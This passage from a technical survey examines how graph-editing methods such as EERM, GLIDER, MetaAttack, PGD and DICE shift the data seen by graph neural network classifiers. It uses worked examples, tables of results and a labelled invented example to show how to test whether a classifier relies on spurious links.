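P_k is the table of scores, and α_g and α_f are learning rates. The classifier's update uses ordinary gradients because the edited graphs are already fixed. The paper's Appendix A calls the reward the "inverse loss", but the paper's algorithm uses the variance J1, which matches the stated objective.

The reward carries little information about any one edit. It is a variance, which is never negative, so every draw becomes more likely after an update. Good edits gain more probability than others only because they tend to coincide with larger rewards. All the generators also share the same reward, so on Cora, with s = 1 and ten generators, 27,080 draws receive the same score.

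A generator makes s draws for each of the N nodes, so it can flip at most sN links. On Cora, even s = 1 allows 2,708 flips, about half the number of links in the graph. The actual number can be lower because some draws may repeat, and a node that picks itself changes nothing, since Ā − A is 0 on the diagonal. This budget doesn't limit how many nodes can pick the same partner, so a single paper could gain thousands of links. Each row has its own draws, so an undirected graph also needs a rule for copying each edit to the opposite direction.

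### GLIDER's topology step

In *Graphs Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same editor in a method called GLIDER, but change the node features first. An encoder splits each node's features into a part meant to carry the label and a part meant to vary between environments. GLIDER replaces the second part with random noise and decodes the result into new features X′. Its K generators then edit the links of the graph (A, X′). They again use one score per pair of nodes and s draws per node, and train the scores using REINFORCE with variance as the objective.

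EERM trains its generators to choose which edges to add or remove, although Tian and colleagues partly attribute its weak results on sparse graphs of university web pages to "randomly adding and subtracting edges". GLIDER's topology step chooses edges by the same rule. The two methods differ mainly in that GLIDER also changes node features.

In the 2024 experiments, adding the topology step to the feature change raised GLIDER's average accuracy from 27.8% to 34.8% on the web pages and from 50.8% to 51.8% on graphs from the DBLP computer-science bibliography. It lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 53.1% on one combination of university Facebook networks. The value of editing links in training therefore seems to depend heavily on the dataset.

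The order of GLIDER's two steps also matters when testing whether a classifier relies on links. The final graph differs from the original in both features and links. Comparing it with (A, X′) instead isolates the change in links, although the classifier is then already working with unfamiliar features.

### A score for each pair, or a network that scores pairs

Each score table in EERM and GLIDER is specific to one graph. On Cora, where each node is a paper, a table has 7.3 million entries, and a paper added later has no row. Each entry is a separate number, so the table also doesn't show why one pair of nodes scores higher than another.

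The alternative is a network that computes a pair's score from the features of its two nodes. Fu and colleagues give this formula for the probability of flipping a pair:

P_ij = σ(MLP([x_i ‖ x_j ‖ e_ij]))

The symbol ‖ joins lists of numbers, x_i and x_j are the nodes' features, and e_ij holds optional features of the link. The MLP is a small neural network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The network's parameter count depends on the number of features but not the number of nodes. After training, the network can score node pairs in any graph whose features have the same meaning, including one that no classifier was trained on.

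A feature-based editor is less precise than a table of scores. If two papers contain the same words, it gives their links to any third paper the same score, so it can't single out one of them. It has to follow general rules such as "link papers with dissimilar vocabularies". This may be an advantage in a test, because a shift that follows a rule is easier to describe and reproduce.

AdvSynGNN doesn't draw edits from these probabilities. It uses them directly to form fractional links:

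A′_ij = A_ij(1 − P_ij) + (1 − A_ij)P_ij

If P_ij = 0.3, an absent link gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing link gets a weight of 0.7. For any two different nodes, this is the earlier edit formula with the probability P_ij replacing the 0 or 1 in B. The classifier's loss then changes smoothly with P, so ordinary gradients can train the editor.

Fractional links make it harder to stay within an edit budget. AdvSynGNN trains a second network, the discriminator, to penalise graphs that look unrealistic, and the paper also mentions "engineering constraints to prevent excessive perturbation". A realistic-looking graph can still contain many edits. On Cora, an average flip probability of 0.1% per node pair implies about 3,665 expected flips, roughly two-thirds of the number of links.

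### Gumbel-softmax

Gumbel-softmax makes random edits that are close to 0 or 1 while still allowing ordinary gradients. For a yes-or-no edit with probability p, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

b = σ([log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / τ)

The temperature τ controls how close b is to 0 or 1. With p = 0.3, two possible draws give:

| Random draw u | b at τ = 1 | b at τ = 0.1 |
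|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.995 |

At any temperature, b is above one half exactly when u is above 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. Because all the randomness comes from u, b changes smoothly with p, so gradients can pass from the classifier's loss back to the editor. To choose one partner from many, the general version adds random noise to each option's log-probability and then applies a softmax.

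At a temperature of τ = 1, the link values are far from the 0s and 1s of a real graph. Lowering τ to 0.1 brings them close, but the gradient becomes nearly zero for most draws and large for the few near the threshold.

Hoffmann, Galke and Scherp (2025), in *Gumbel-MPNN*, used τ = 0.1 with a small network that scores node pairs from their features. Their editor helps the classifier, since both are trained to reduce the classification loss. For example, it can add useful links between distant nodes. It scores only a shortlist of pairs, such as each node's three or five most similar nodes, because scoring every pair takes too much memory on large graphs.

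Hoffmann and colleagues preferred Gumbel-softmax because estimating gradients from random samples, as REINFORCE does, takes a lot of computation and converges slowly. But REINFORCE needs only the value of the reward, so it works even when the classifier's internal calculations are hidden. Gumbel-softmax needs a classifier that accepts fractional links and can pass gradients through them.

A reinforcement-learning editor can easily go beyond changing links between existing nodes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes NIPA, an attack that adds fake nodes and chooses their links and labels one step at a time. These additional changes would make it harder to interpret a test of whether a classifier relies on spurious structure.

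### Three uses for an editor

Wu and colleagues built EERM's editor, a set of generators, to make extra training environments. The generators change with the classifier during training and have no role afterward. Wu and colleagues evaluated the classifier on other data, including graphs from different domains and later years. GLIDER and AdvSynGNN also edit graphs for training. Xu and colleagues do the same in their adversarial training, using PGD to generate difficult graphs for the classifier to learn from.

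An attack uses the same methods to find the most damaging edits within a budget, against either one trained classifier or any classifier that will be trained on the graph. PGD and MetaAttack were designed for this. Their results are close to a worst case, which may be very unlike the changes that occur in ordinary use.

A held-out test evaluates every classifier on the same edited graphs, which none of them trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a simple version with a random editor. They trained the models on Cora without extra links, then added between 100 and 50,000 links at test time. For each link, they drew a test paper, then a class, then a second paper from that class. Cora has seven classes, so about six in seven of these links join papers from different classes. Their own model lost less accuracy than a GCN, a GAT or a GCN trained with random link deletions. The comparison was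 fair in one respect, because the editor used no information about any of the models.

Turning EERM's editor into a held-out test would take more work:

- **Freeze the editor.** If the generators keep adapting, each classifier faces different graphs, and a small drop might only mean that the generators trained poorly against that classifier. The simplest solution is to save the edited graphs, with several random draws for each setting, and use the same files for every classifier.

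- **Use separate surrogate models.** An editor trained against a GCN will tend to find edits that hurt GCNs. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* describes MetaAttack as very powerful partly because its surrogate resembled the model under attack, and used smaller budgets for it than for random edits and DICE. A fairer test would use several surrogates with different designs, exclude them from the models tested, and report results for each surrogate separately. Random editors and DICE avoid the problem entirely.

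- **Keep the test editor apart from any training editor.** A classifier trained with EERM has already practised on graphs from variance-maximising generators. Testing it on more of them would favour it over a classifier trained with ERM, even if it had learned nothing that carries over to other shifts.

- **Produce edits for the test graph.** EERM's score table covers only the nodes of the graph it trained on. A test on unseen nodes needs either a new table, trained against a surrogate on the test graph, or a network that scores pairs from their features. The editor may use the test labels, provided that no classifier under test sees them.

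- **Make real edits within a fixed budget.** Fractional links have to become 0s and 1s, and the total budget needs a local budget alongside it.

The objective has to change as well. Maximising variance gives the generators no reason to edit any particular kind of link, so a drop wouldn't show which links the classifier relied on. A mask M can restrict the editor to the pattern in question:

A' = A + M∘B∘(Ā − A)

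M is 1 for the pairs that the editor may change and 0 for all others. DICE is a special case in which M comes from the labels and B is chosen at random. A trained editor could use the same M and budget but search for the most damaging B. The difference between its result and DICE's would then measure how much the choice of links matters among the pairs that M allows.

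## How the editor's design shapes the shift

Two editors with the same budget can shift the data in very different ways, depending on which nodes receive the edits, whether they add or delete links, and what they optimise.

### A measure of the shift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, measure the shift using x̃, the mean of a node's own features and its direct neighbours' features. For each class, they compare the distribution of x̃ among training nodes with its distribution among test nodes, and then average over the classes:

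shift = (1/|C|) Σ_c D_KL( p_train(x̃ | y = c), p_test(x̃ | y = c) )

C is the set of classes, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The measure assumes that training and test nodes have the same distribution before any edits, and it leaves out neighbours more than one step away.

Suppose two classes are equally common and each node has one feature, normally distributed with mean +μ in the first class, mean −μ in the second, and standard deviation σ in both. Every node has four neighbours, three of them in its own class. For a node in the first class, x̃ averages four values with mean +μ (the node's own and three neighbours') and one with mean −μ, so x̃ has mean 0.6μ and variance σ²/5.

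Now edit the training nodes only. Adding one link to a node of the other class lowers the mean to (4 − 2)μ/6 = 0.33μ. Deleting one link to a node of the same class lowers it to (3 − 1)μ/4 = 0.5μ. For two normal distributions with means m and variances s²,

D_KL = ½ [ (m_train − m_test)²/s²_test + ln(s²_test/s²_train) + s²_train/s²_test − 1 ]

The first term depends on the means and the rest depends on the variances. With μ = σ, the results are:

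| Edit to every training node | Mean of x̃ | Variance of x̃ | KL from means | KL from variances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one cross-class link | 0.33μ | σ²/6 | 0.178 | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| Delete one same-class link | 0.50μ | σ²/4 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.04 |

The second class gives the same values by symmetry, so these are also the averages over classes.

### Adding links and deleting links

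The addition causes almost five times as much shift as the deletion, although each uses one unit of budget. The new neighbour's expected value is 1.6μ away from the node's current average, while the deleted neighbour's is 0.4μ away.

Gradient editors mostly add links too. Li and colleagues report that roughly 80% of MetaAttack's edits are additions. This could be because sparse graphs have more links to add than to delete. To check, they built a graph of 300 nodes in two classes and linked every same-class pair, which makes the numbers of possible additions and deletions almost equal. MetaAttack still made 814 additions and 311 deletions with a 5% budget, and 2,087 additions and 163 deletions with a 10% budget.

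Their Theorem 5.1 says that adding cross-class links around training nodes always causes a larger shift than deleting same-class links, under two conditions:

Δk/(t(k + 1)) ≤ 1 − ln 2 and (2h − 1)t > Δ

Δ is the budget as a share of the links, k is the number of links per node, t is the share of nodes in training and h is the homophily. According to the proof, additions contribute more than deletions through both the means and the variances. For the variances, the proof differentiates a base-2 logarithm, but the KL formula uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, deletions contribute more, as the table above shows.

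The theorem therefore holds only if the class means are far enough apart. If μ is only 0.1σ in the example, the deletion causes a shift of 0.014 and the addition 0.010, even though both conditions hold. This exception matters little in practice, because a feature that separates the classes so weakly does little to help a classifier.

The KL measure also mixes covariate shift with concept shift. In the example, a node with x̃ = 0.3σ belongs to the first class with probability 86% before editing and 77% after either edit. The log-odds are proportional to the number of same-class values in the average minus the number of cross-class values, and this difference falls from 3 to 2 with either edit. Adding and deleting therefore change the relation between x̃ and the label equally, and the larger KL value for additions comes from how far they move the inputs.

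Editors built for training make different edits from those built for attack. *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists nine methods that edit links to improve training, seven of which only delete links. All eleven attacks it lists can add and delete links. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also defines its random edge edits as deletions only. If a classifier was trained only with deletions, a test that mostly adds links would present a shift unlike those in its training.

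### Editing training nodes, test nodes or both

In the next table, the editor adds one cross-class link to every node in the chosen group, again with μ = σ. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of x̃. Zero is the best cut-off in every row because the edits are symmetric between the two classes.

| Nodes edited | Homophily around edited nodes | Measured shift | Accuracy on test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
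| None | 0.75 | 0 | 91% |
| Training nodes only | 0.60 | 0.19 | 91% |
| Test nodes only | 0.60 | 0.22 | 79% |
| Both | 0.60 | 0 | 79% |

The second and third shifts differ slightly because KL divergence is not symmetric. Editing both groups lowers homophily everywhere, but the measured shift is zero because the training and test distributions move together. Accuracy still falls because the averages of the two classes overlap more. Editing only the training nodes produces a clear shift with no loss of accuracy. A large measured shift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a drop in accuracy.

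The measure also depends on which graph supplies the training distribution. If the edits come after training, the classifier's weights still reflect the original graph, so the relevant comparison is between the original training averages and the edited test averages. This gives 0.22 in the last row as well. Calculating both distributions from the edited graph would miss this shift completely.

Li and colleagues use the cancellation to explain why DICE does less damage than gradient editors when the classifier trains on the edited graph. DICE applies one random rule to the whole graph, so it tends to move training and test nodes in the same direction. To test this, they made MetaAttack's links between training and test nodes one-way. Links that carried features only into training nodes did more damage than the original two-way links, while those that carried features only into test nodes did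 much less.

The symmetric example suggests the opposite result, because editing only the training nodes does not lower accuracy there. Real edits probably affect some classes more than others, which shifts the classifier's cut-offs. The experiment also trained on only 10% of the nodes, so each training node received many edits.

### Training-set size and the intention score

To describe where edits land, Li and colleagues sort them into three blocks: edits between two training nodes, between a training node and a test node, and between two test nodes. The intention score of a block is

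IS = (share of all edits in the block) / (share of the graph in the block)

A score of 1 means a block receives edits in proportion to its size. The published formula measures a block's size by its original links, but the reported scores match those calculated using its share of node pairs. In the reported scores, every node outside the training set also counts as a test node.

These are the results on Cora with a 10% budget, where a GCN trains on the edited graph:

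| Editor | Nodes in training | Train–train | Train–test | Test–test | Accuracy without edits | Accuracy with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttack | 10% | 11.881 | 4.862 | 0.007 | 83.56% | 71.62% |
| MetaAttack | 50% | 0.798 | 1.150 | 0.901 | 87.22% | 83.05% |
| MetaAttack | 90% | 0.364 | 3.426 | 8.893 | 93.69% | 79.38% |
| PGD | 10% | 22.178 | 4.279 | 0.002 | 83.56% | 77.92% |
| PGD | 50% | 2.107 | 0.931 | 0.008 | 87.22% | 86.91% |
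| PGD | 90% | 1.107 | 0.473 | 0.000 | 93.69% | 93.54% |

The scores measure the density of edits among each type of node pair, not each type's share of all edits. With 10% of nodes in training, only 1% of node pairs join two training nodes, so the training–training score of 11.881 corresponds to about 12% of the edits. The other 88% join a training node to a test node. With 90% of nodes in training, the test–test score of 8.893 corresponds to 9% of the edits, while 62% join a training node to a test node.

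MetaAttack concentrates its edits on whichever group is smaller and does the most damage when the groups are very unequal in size. PGD keeps editing around training nodes even when they make up most of the graph, and in that case its effect almost disappears.

Li and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 explains why small groups are easier to shift. If an editor spreads cross-class links evenly over the training nodes, each receives Δk/t new neighbours, where Δ is the editing budget, k is the number of links per node and t is the share of nodes in training. With four links per node and a 10% budget, each training node gains four new neighbours when 10% of nodes are in training and 0.44 when 90% are. In the two-class example, the corresponding shifts are 1.34 and 0.04.

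The data split can change how strong an editor appears. With a 5% budget, MetaAttack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.56% to 76.36% when 10% of nodes were used for training. With the commonly used split of 20 training nodes per class, it lowered accuracy from 81.23% to 63.79%.

The same arithmetic applies to test nodes when the edits come after training. A 10% budget adds an average of four neighbours per test node if the test set is a tenth of the graph, but only half a neighbour if it is four-fifths. Reporting the number of edits per test node makes results from different splits easier to compare.

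### Which nodes enter the loss, and which gradient

Where an editor makes most of its edits depends largely on whether its loss covers the training nodes or the other nodes, and on whether it uses an ordinary gradient or a meta-gradient. Li and colleagues varied both in MetaAttack, again on Cora with a 10% budget and a GCN trained on the edited graph. The edit counts are for a training set containing 10% of the nodes.

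| Gradient | Nodes in the loss | Train–train edits | Train–test edits | Test–test edits | Accuracy, 10% in training | Accuracy, 80% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Training | 73 | 432 | 1 | 73.37% | 88.35% |
| Meta | Other | 60 | 442 | 3 | 71.62% | 80.32% |
| Ordinary | Training | 74 | 431 | 1 | 79.94% | 87.52% |
| Ordinary | Other | 0 | 73 | 433 | 81.73% | 81.44% |

With an ordinary gradient, the edits cluster around the nodes in the loss. A meta-gradient also accounts for how links around training nodes affect the learned weights. So when the loss is computed on nodes outside the training set, switching from an ordinary gradient to a meta-gradient moves nearly all the edits from test–test pairs to pairs that include a training node.

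Location explains only part of the effect, because using the meta-gradient also yields better node pairs. The first and third rows have almost identical edit counts, yet the edits chosen with the meta-gradient reduce accuracy by 6.6 points more when 10% of nodes are used for training.

A separate experiment with PGD compared edits made at test time with edits made before training. Accuracy without edits was 83.56%.

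| Nodes in PGD's loss | Accuracy, edits at test time | Accuracy, edits before training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 83.39% | 77.92% |
| Other | 81.94% | 83.55% |

These results contradict one of the paper's practical tips. For edits at test time, Li and colleagues sensibly recommend leaving the training nodes alone, but they also recommend avoiding the loss on the other nodes unless the editor uses meta-gradients. In their table, that loss does more damage at test time than the training loss. Their appendix likewise describes the training loss as effective before training and ineffective at test time. Their advice about the loss suits edits made before training with a small training set, so they seem to have put it under the wrong heading.

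Even the better loss lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points at test time, although most of its edits join two test nodes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large test set, which spreads the edits thinly, and to cross-entropy loss, which uses many of them on nodes that the classifier already gets wrong. The small drop is weak evidence that the GCN doesn't rely on its links, since *EvA* reports an attack that did far more damage to a GCN on Cora-ML with the same percentage budget.

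The type of loss has less influence on where the edits are made. Li and colleagues replaced MetaAttack's cross-entropy with a margin loss and with a cross-entropy that counts only correctly classified nodes. All three versions edited mainly around training nodes when the training set was small, and their edits shifted towards test nodes when it was large. Using the true test labels instead of predicted ones also made little difference, with accuracies of 71.33% and 71.62% at a 10% budget on Cora.

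An editor for test-time edits should therefore compute its loss on the test nodes, excluding those the surrogate already misclassifies. It doesn't need a meta-gradient, because the classifier isn't retrained after the edits.

### Concentrated edits and DICE-Control

MetaAttack differs from DICE in both where it edits and which node pairs it chooses. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021) isolates the effect of location by comparing two versions of DICE on Cora. DICE-Free edits anywhere in the graph. DICE-Control makes 10% of its edits between two training nodes and 90% between a training node and a non-training node, which is close to MetaAttack's pattern.

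DICE-Control and DICE-Free did similar damage with small budgets, but with a 50% budget, the error rate was 56% higher under DICE-Control than under DICE-Free. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that moving edits to the smaller of the training and test sets strengthened both DICE and a fully random editor. On a large arXiv citation network, the test set was smaller, with 29% of nodes compared with 54% in the training set.

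Zhan and Pei also kept MetaAttack's edited graph but trained the GCN on the validation nodes instead of the original training nodes. Accuracy rose from 71.59% to 81.19% with a 10% budget and from 55.88% to 80.50% with a 20% budget. Most of the damage therefore depended on training the GCN on the original training nodes. A drop in accuracy from this kind of editing is weak evidence that the same links would mislead a classifier trained on different nodes.

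Their own editor tries to avoid this dependence. It divides the nodes into groups and computes a meta-gradient with each group in turn as the training set. It adds up the scores for each node pair and discards pairs whose scores vary too much between groups. This spreads the edits over the graph, which makes the result less specific to one split but also shifts the training nodes along with the test nodes.

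The number of links a node already has also matters. In the two-class example, a node with 40 neighbours, 30 of them in its own class, has an average of 0.51μ. Adding a cross-class link lowers it to 0.48μ, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.03 instead of 0.19. Li and colleagues give this stability as the reason attacks tend to avoid well-connected nodes. A drop in overall accuracy may therefore come mostly from papers with few citations, so reporting accuracy separately by number of links would help.

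### Edits that share a node

Edits can reinforce or cancel each other when they share a node. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate the expected change in a network's output over a distribution of node features, rather than for the worst possible features. For a layer that simply sums neighbours' features, the expected squared change is

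Σ (K_uu + K_vv) + 2 Σ σ_uv σ_uv′ K_vv′

The first sum runs over the edited pairs u–v, and the second over pairs of edits that share a node u. The entries of K are expected products of two nodes' features, and σ is +1 for an added link and −1 for a deleted one.

Suppose each node's feature has an expected square of 1, and the features of two different nodes have an expected product of 0.5 if the nodes share a class and −0.5 otherwise. If two edits don't share a node, the expected squared changes in the nodes' neighbour sums total 4. Adding links from one node to two nodes of the same class raises the total to 4 + 2(0.5) = 5, because the new neighbours tend to change that node's sum in the same direction. Adding one of those links and deleting the other gives 4 − 2(0.5) = 3.

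DICE's rule also fits the formula. If it adds a cross-class neighbour v to a node and deletes a same-class neighbour v′, the two edits have opposite signs and K_vv′ is −0.5. The product of the signs and K_vv′ is therefore positive, and the total is again 5. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a justification for DICE. But DICE chooses pairs at random, so on a large graph with a small budget few of its edits will share a node.

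The best pattern of edits also depends on the layer. If the layer uses differences between neighbouring nodes instead of sums, two additions or two deletions at a shared node reinforce each other.

Zhang and colleagues built an editor, Prob-PGD, that maximises the expected change without using labels. They made 1,000 edits to Cora, equal to about 18% of its links, and tested classifiers trained on the original graph. SGC is a simplified GCN, and GIN sums neighbours' values instead of averaging them as a GCN does.

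| Editor | GCN accuracy | SGC accuracy | GIN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 80.06% | 80.33% | 74.92% |
| Random | 78.30% | 78.12% | 71.75% |
| Worst-case PGD | 78.47% | 78.30% | 73.76% |
| Prob-PGD | 77.88% | 77.49% | 56.67% |

Prob-PGD lowered GIN's accuracy by 18 points but the GCN's by only 2, barely more than random edits did. A likely reason is that GIN sums over neighbours, so each added neighbour can increase the result, while the GCN's average stays within the range of the values it combines. Changing a network's output more does not necessarily push it towards a wrong class. Prob-PGD changed the GCN's output 14% more than random edits did, but lowered its accuracy by only another 0.4 points.

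### Preserving, lowering or raising homophily

Attacks often create links between very dissimilar nodes, which makes the edited graph unrealistic and the edits easy to remove. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, studied this problem in attacks that add new nodes rather than editing links between existing ones. They define a node's homophily from features, since an attacker may not know the labels:

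h_u = sim(r_u, X_u), where r_u = Σ_j X_j / √(d_j d_u)

X_u holds the features of node u, the sum runs over its neighbours j, d is a node's number of links and sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine. Their constraint penalises the attack for changing the distribution of h_u across the graph. Without it, optimisation makes the new nodes less and less like their targets, so ignoring links between dissimilar nodes can protect a classifier. In their 2022 tests with 38 defence models on six datasets, attacks with the constraint got past such defences and did more damage than earlier attacks.

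An edge editor can't adjust features this way, so it would have to choose among existing pairs. Zhan and Pei do this with a cut-off. They divide the number of words two papers share by the number that appear in either, and their editor can't link the papers if the result is too low.

An editor can cause a shift even when it keeps homophily constant. In the two-class example, suppose the editor gives each test node four more neighbours, three of them from the node's own class. Homophily stays at 0.75 and the mean of x̃ hardly changes, but its variance falls from σ²/5 to σ²/9. The measured shift is 0.11, and accuracy rises from 91% to 95%. To isolate the effect of which nodes are linked, an editor would also have to preserve the number of links per node.

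An editor constrained to preserve label homophily could also change the mix of a node's other-class neighbours. Wang and colleagues linked this mix to spurious features. Chen and colleagues' feature-based constraint would limit some of these edits.

Liu and colleagues use homophily both to improve training and to attack it. Their method deletes cross-class links and adds same-class ones to improve training, and does the opposite to attack. It edits only the training part of the graph. In their 2024 experiments, a GCN's accuracy on Cora was 81.7% without edits, 82.2% with the helpful edits and 80.1% with the harmful ones. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, the corresponding figures were 79.4%, 79.9% and 76.7%. Gains of half a point, averaged over five runs, are weak evidence that the helpful edits work, but the direction is the same for all four GNNs and three datasets tested.

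A second version of their attack first deletes bridges, which are links whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. On the Citeseer citation network, the first version lowered the accuracy of a GNN called DAGNN from 75.3% to 73.8%, and the second lowered it to 64.1%. Both versions reduce homophily, so homophily alone doesn't describe the shift. Deleting bridges also cuts paths through which features could reach a node.

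Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Attack-caused Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection*, used an attack to give the training and test sets different levels of heterophily (the share of cross-class links). They used this shift to evaluate their own method for finding anomalous nodes. Their setup is close to a held-out edge-editing test, but it varies the amount of heterophily rather than comparing editor designs.

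*Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024), which treats attacks as a form of distribution shift, reports that more effective attacks tend to be easier to defend against. A test that uses the most damaging editor could therefore favour classifiers that merely filter out odd-looking links.

### Score tables and networks that score pairs

An editor with a separate score for every node pair can treat any training node differently from any test node. A network that scores pairs from their features usually can't, because a paper's words don't indicate whether it is in the training or test set. With a random split, both sets have a similar mix of words, so a feature-based editor should have intention scores near 1 in every block. This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result.

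If the inference is right, applying a feature-based editor to the whole graph before training would shift both groups in similar ways, as DICE does, so the measured shift could be small even with a large budget. A test designer could avoid this by applying the editor only to the test nodes. The inference is weaker if the split follows publication year or another property that can be predicted from the words. A large network might also memorise individual papers from Cora's 1,433 word features.

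A feature-based editor should also produce more edits that reinforce each other. If it learns to link a paper to others with a certain vocabulary, the new neighbours will tend to have similar features. According to Zhang and colleagues' formula, adding several similar neighbours to one node changes a summing layer's output more than adding unrelated ones does. But their results for the GCN suggest that such edits may not lower accuracy much more than random edits do.

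EERM's score table limits how many edits can join two training nodes, because each node makes the same number of draws and such an edit must come from a training node's draw. If 10% of the nodes are training nodes and every draw produces a different edit, at most 10% of the edits can join two training nodes. The maximum intention score is then 10, below MetaAttack's 11.881. But nothing limits how often other nodes can pick a training node, so EERM's generators could still concentrate nearly all their edits around the training set.

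Intention scores need only the edited graph and the data split. Running both kinds of editor on the same graph, with the same budget, surrogate model and loss, would show whether feature-based scoring spreads edits more evenly.

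## What a drop in accuracy shows about reliance

When a classifier loses accuracy on an edited graph, the argument that it relied on spurious links runs as follows:

1. The edits changed the spurious links and nothing else that the classifier uses.
2. The correct labels stayed the same.
3. The classifier, with its weights fixed, lost accuracy.
4. Therefore, the classifier relied on those links.

A drop in accuracy after an edit shows that a classifier relies on spurious structure only if the edit changes nothing but that structure and leaves the correct labels the same. The drop itself can be measured. Whether the correct labels stay the same depends on what the links mean, since some edits change them. Changing only the spurious structure is hard because one edit changes several things at once. For example, deleting a citation removes the cited paper's words from the average over the citing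 paper's neighbours, leaves the citing paper with fewer neighbours and may change homophily.

The conclusion also requires that the classifier relied on the link pattern, meaning it had learned that the pattern goes with a label and used this to predict. Its predictions can change without such reliance. In the chain of five papers, adding the link 3–5 made the classifier mislabel paper 3, but it can't have relied on a link that didn't exist. The label changed because the classifier's averaging rule includes any new neighbour.

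Accuracy can also miss changes in predictions. If the predictions for 50 papers go from right to wrong and those for another 50 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Comparing predictions paper by paper shows these changes.

### Rival explanations and their controls

A drop in accuracy could have three other explanations. In the table, a node's degree is its number of links, and a features-only network predicts from each node's own features.

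| Rival explanation | Control | Result that supports the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size lowers accuracy | Random edits to other links, at the same rate and with the same effect on degrees | The random edits cost about as much |
| The edits destroyed other, useful links | Edits that reverse the pattern's association with the label, with a features-only network for reference | Reversing the association costs no more than breaking it, and accuracy stays above the features-only level |
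| Nodes now have unfamiliar degrees | Swaps that leave every degree unchanged | The drop disappears |

Running each control at several edit rates avoids having to guess the right budget.

### An invented example

Suppose that in the training data, papers citing a certain group of statistics textbooks are nearly always about probabilistic methods. A tester wants to know whether two GNNs, A and B, rely on this association. To break it, the tester takes a paper that cites one of the textbooks and a paper that cites something else, and swaps the two citations, so every paper keeps its degree. The matched random edits make the same number of swaps among works that are cited equally often in all subjects. All figures in this example are invented.

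| Test graph | GNN A | GNN B | Features-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association kept | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Matched random edits | 88% | 79% | 76% |
| Association broken | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Association reversed | 61% | 77% | 76% |

Both GNNs lose 12 points of accuracy when the association breaks. Swaps unrelated to the textbooks lower A's accuracy by 2 points, so 2 of its 12 points are probably due to disturbing the graph. The remaining 10 points, from 88% to 78%, may be evidence that A relies on the association. Unrelated swaps lower B's accuracy by 11 points, which leaves only 1 point as possible evidence of reliance.

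Reversing the association widens the gap between A and B. A's accuracy falls to 61%, while B's hardly changes. A is now well below the features-only network's accuracy, so the textbook citations are leading it to wrong predictions.

The 10-point difference is only a candidate estimate of reliance, for three reasons. First, subtracting 2 from 12 assumes that the two kinds of damage are additive. Second, the textbooks may differ from the control works in other ways. For instance, they may have more distinctive words, which enter the average of every paper that cites them. Third, the estimate is uncertain. With 1,000 test papers, and treating the two accuracies as independent, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 13 points, before allowing for variation between training runs or between random draws of edits.

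The tester could check the 2-point estimate by swapping textbook citations only between papers on the same subject. This disturbs the same links but keeps the association. If A again scored about 88%, the two controls would agree.

### What random edits remove

Random edits can substantially lower accuracy. In *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization* (2023), Xia, Wang and colleagues trained GNNs on the original citation networks and tested them after adding random links. A GCN's accuracy on Cora was 76.1% with 50% more links and 72.4% with 75% more. Kipf and Welling's GCN scored 81.5% on the unedited graph, although the two experiments may differ in other details. On Pubmed, going from 50% to 75% more links lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. A random control therefore has to use the same dataset as the test.

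Training on edited graphs did not reliably improve accuracy. A GCN trained with EERM, whose generators edit links during training, scored 75.3% and 72.3% on the two edited versions of Cora, slightly below the ordinary GCN. With GCNII, a deeper GNN, EERM scored 79.1% at the lower editing rate, compared with 77.0% for ordinary training.

Random additions are a poor control when the pattern under test is homophily. Most random links in Cora would join papers on different subjects, so adding 50% more links at random lowers homophily from about 0.81 to about 0.6. Subtracting the accuracy loss from random additions would therefore remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

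Keeping degrees fixed doesn't solve this. Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, rewired half the links in graphs by repeatedly picking two at random and swapping one end of each. In the chain of five papers, one such step could replace 1–2 and 4–5 with 1–5 and 2–4. Every paper keeps its degree, but homophily falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and the classifier mislabels papers 1 and 4. The loss of same-subject neighbours can explain these two errors, while unfamiliar degrees can't because no degree has changed.

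A matched control should make the same number of edits as the test and have the same effect on degrees, but leave the association under test unchanged. If the test targets a narrow pattern, such as textbook citations, the control can edit many other links. If it targets homophily, the control has to swap neighbours for others with the same label.

### Lost help and active harm

Comparing the classifier with a features-only network shows whether edited links have stopped helping or have started to mislead. In the previous section's two-class example, μ = σ, every node has four neighbours, three of them in its own class, and the classifier uses the sign of the averaged feature. A classifier that uses only the sign of the node's own feature is right 84% of the time. The next table shows the effect of adding links to every test node. When the links go to random nodes, half of those nodes belong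 to each class.

| Links added per test node | Accuracy, links to the other class | Accuracy, links to random nodes | Accuracy, features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 84% |
| 1 | 79% | 87% | 84% |
| 2 | 65% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 50% | 82% | 84% |

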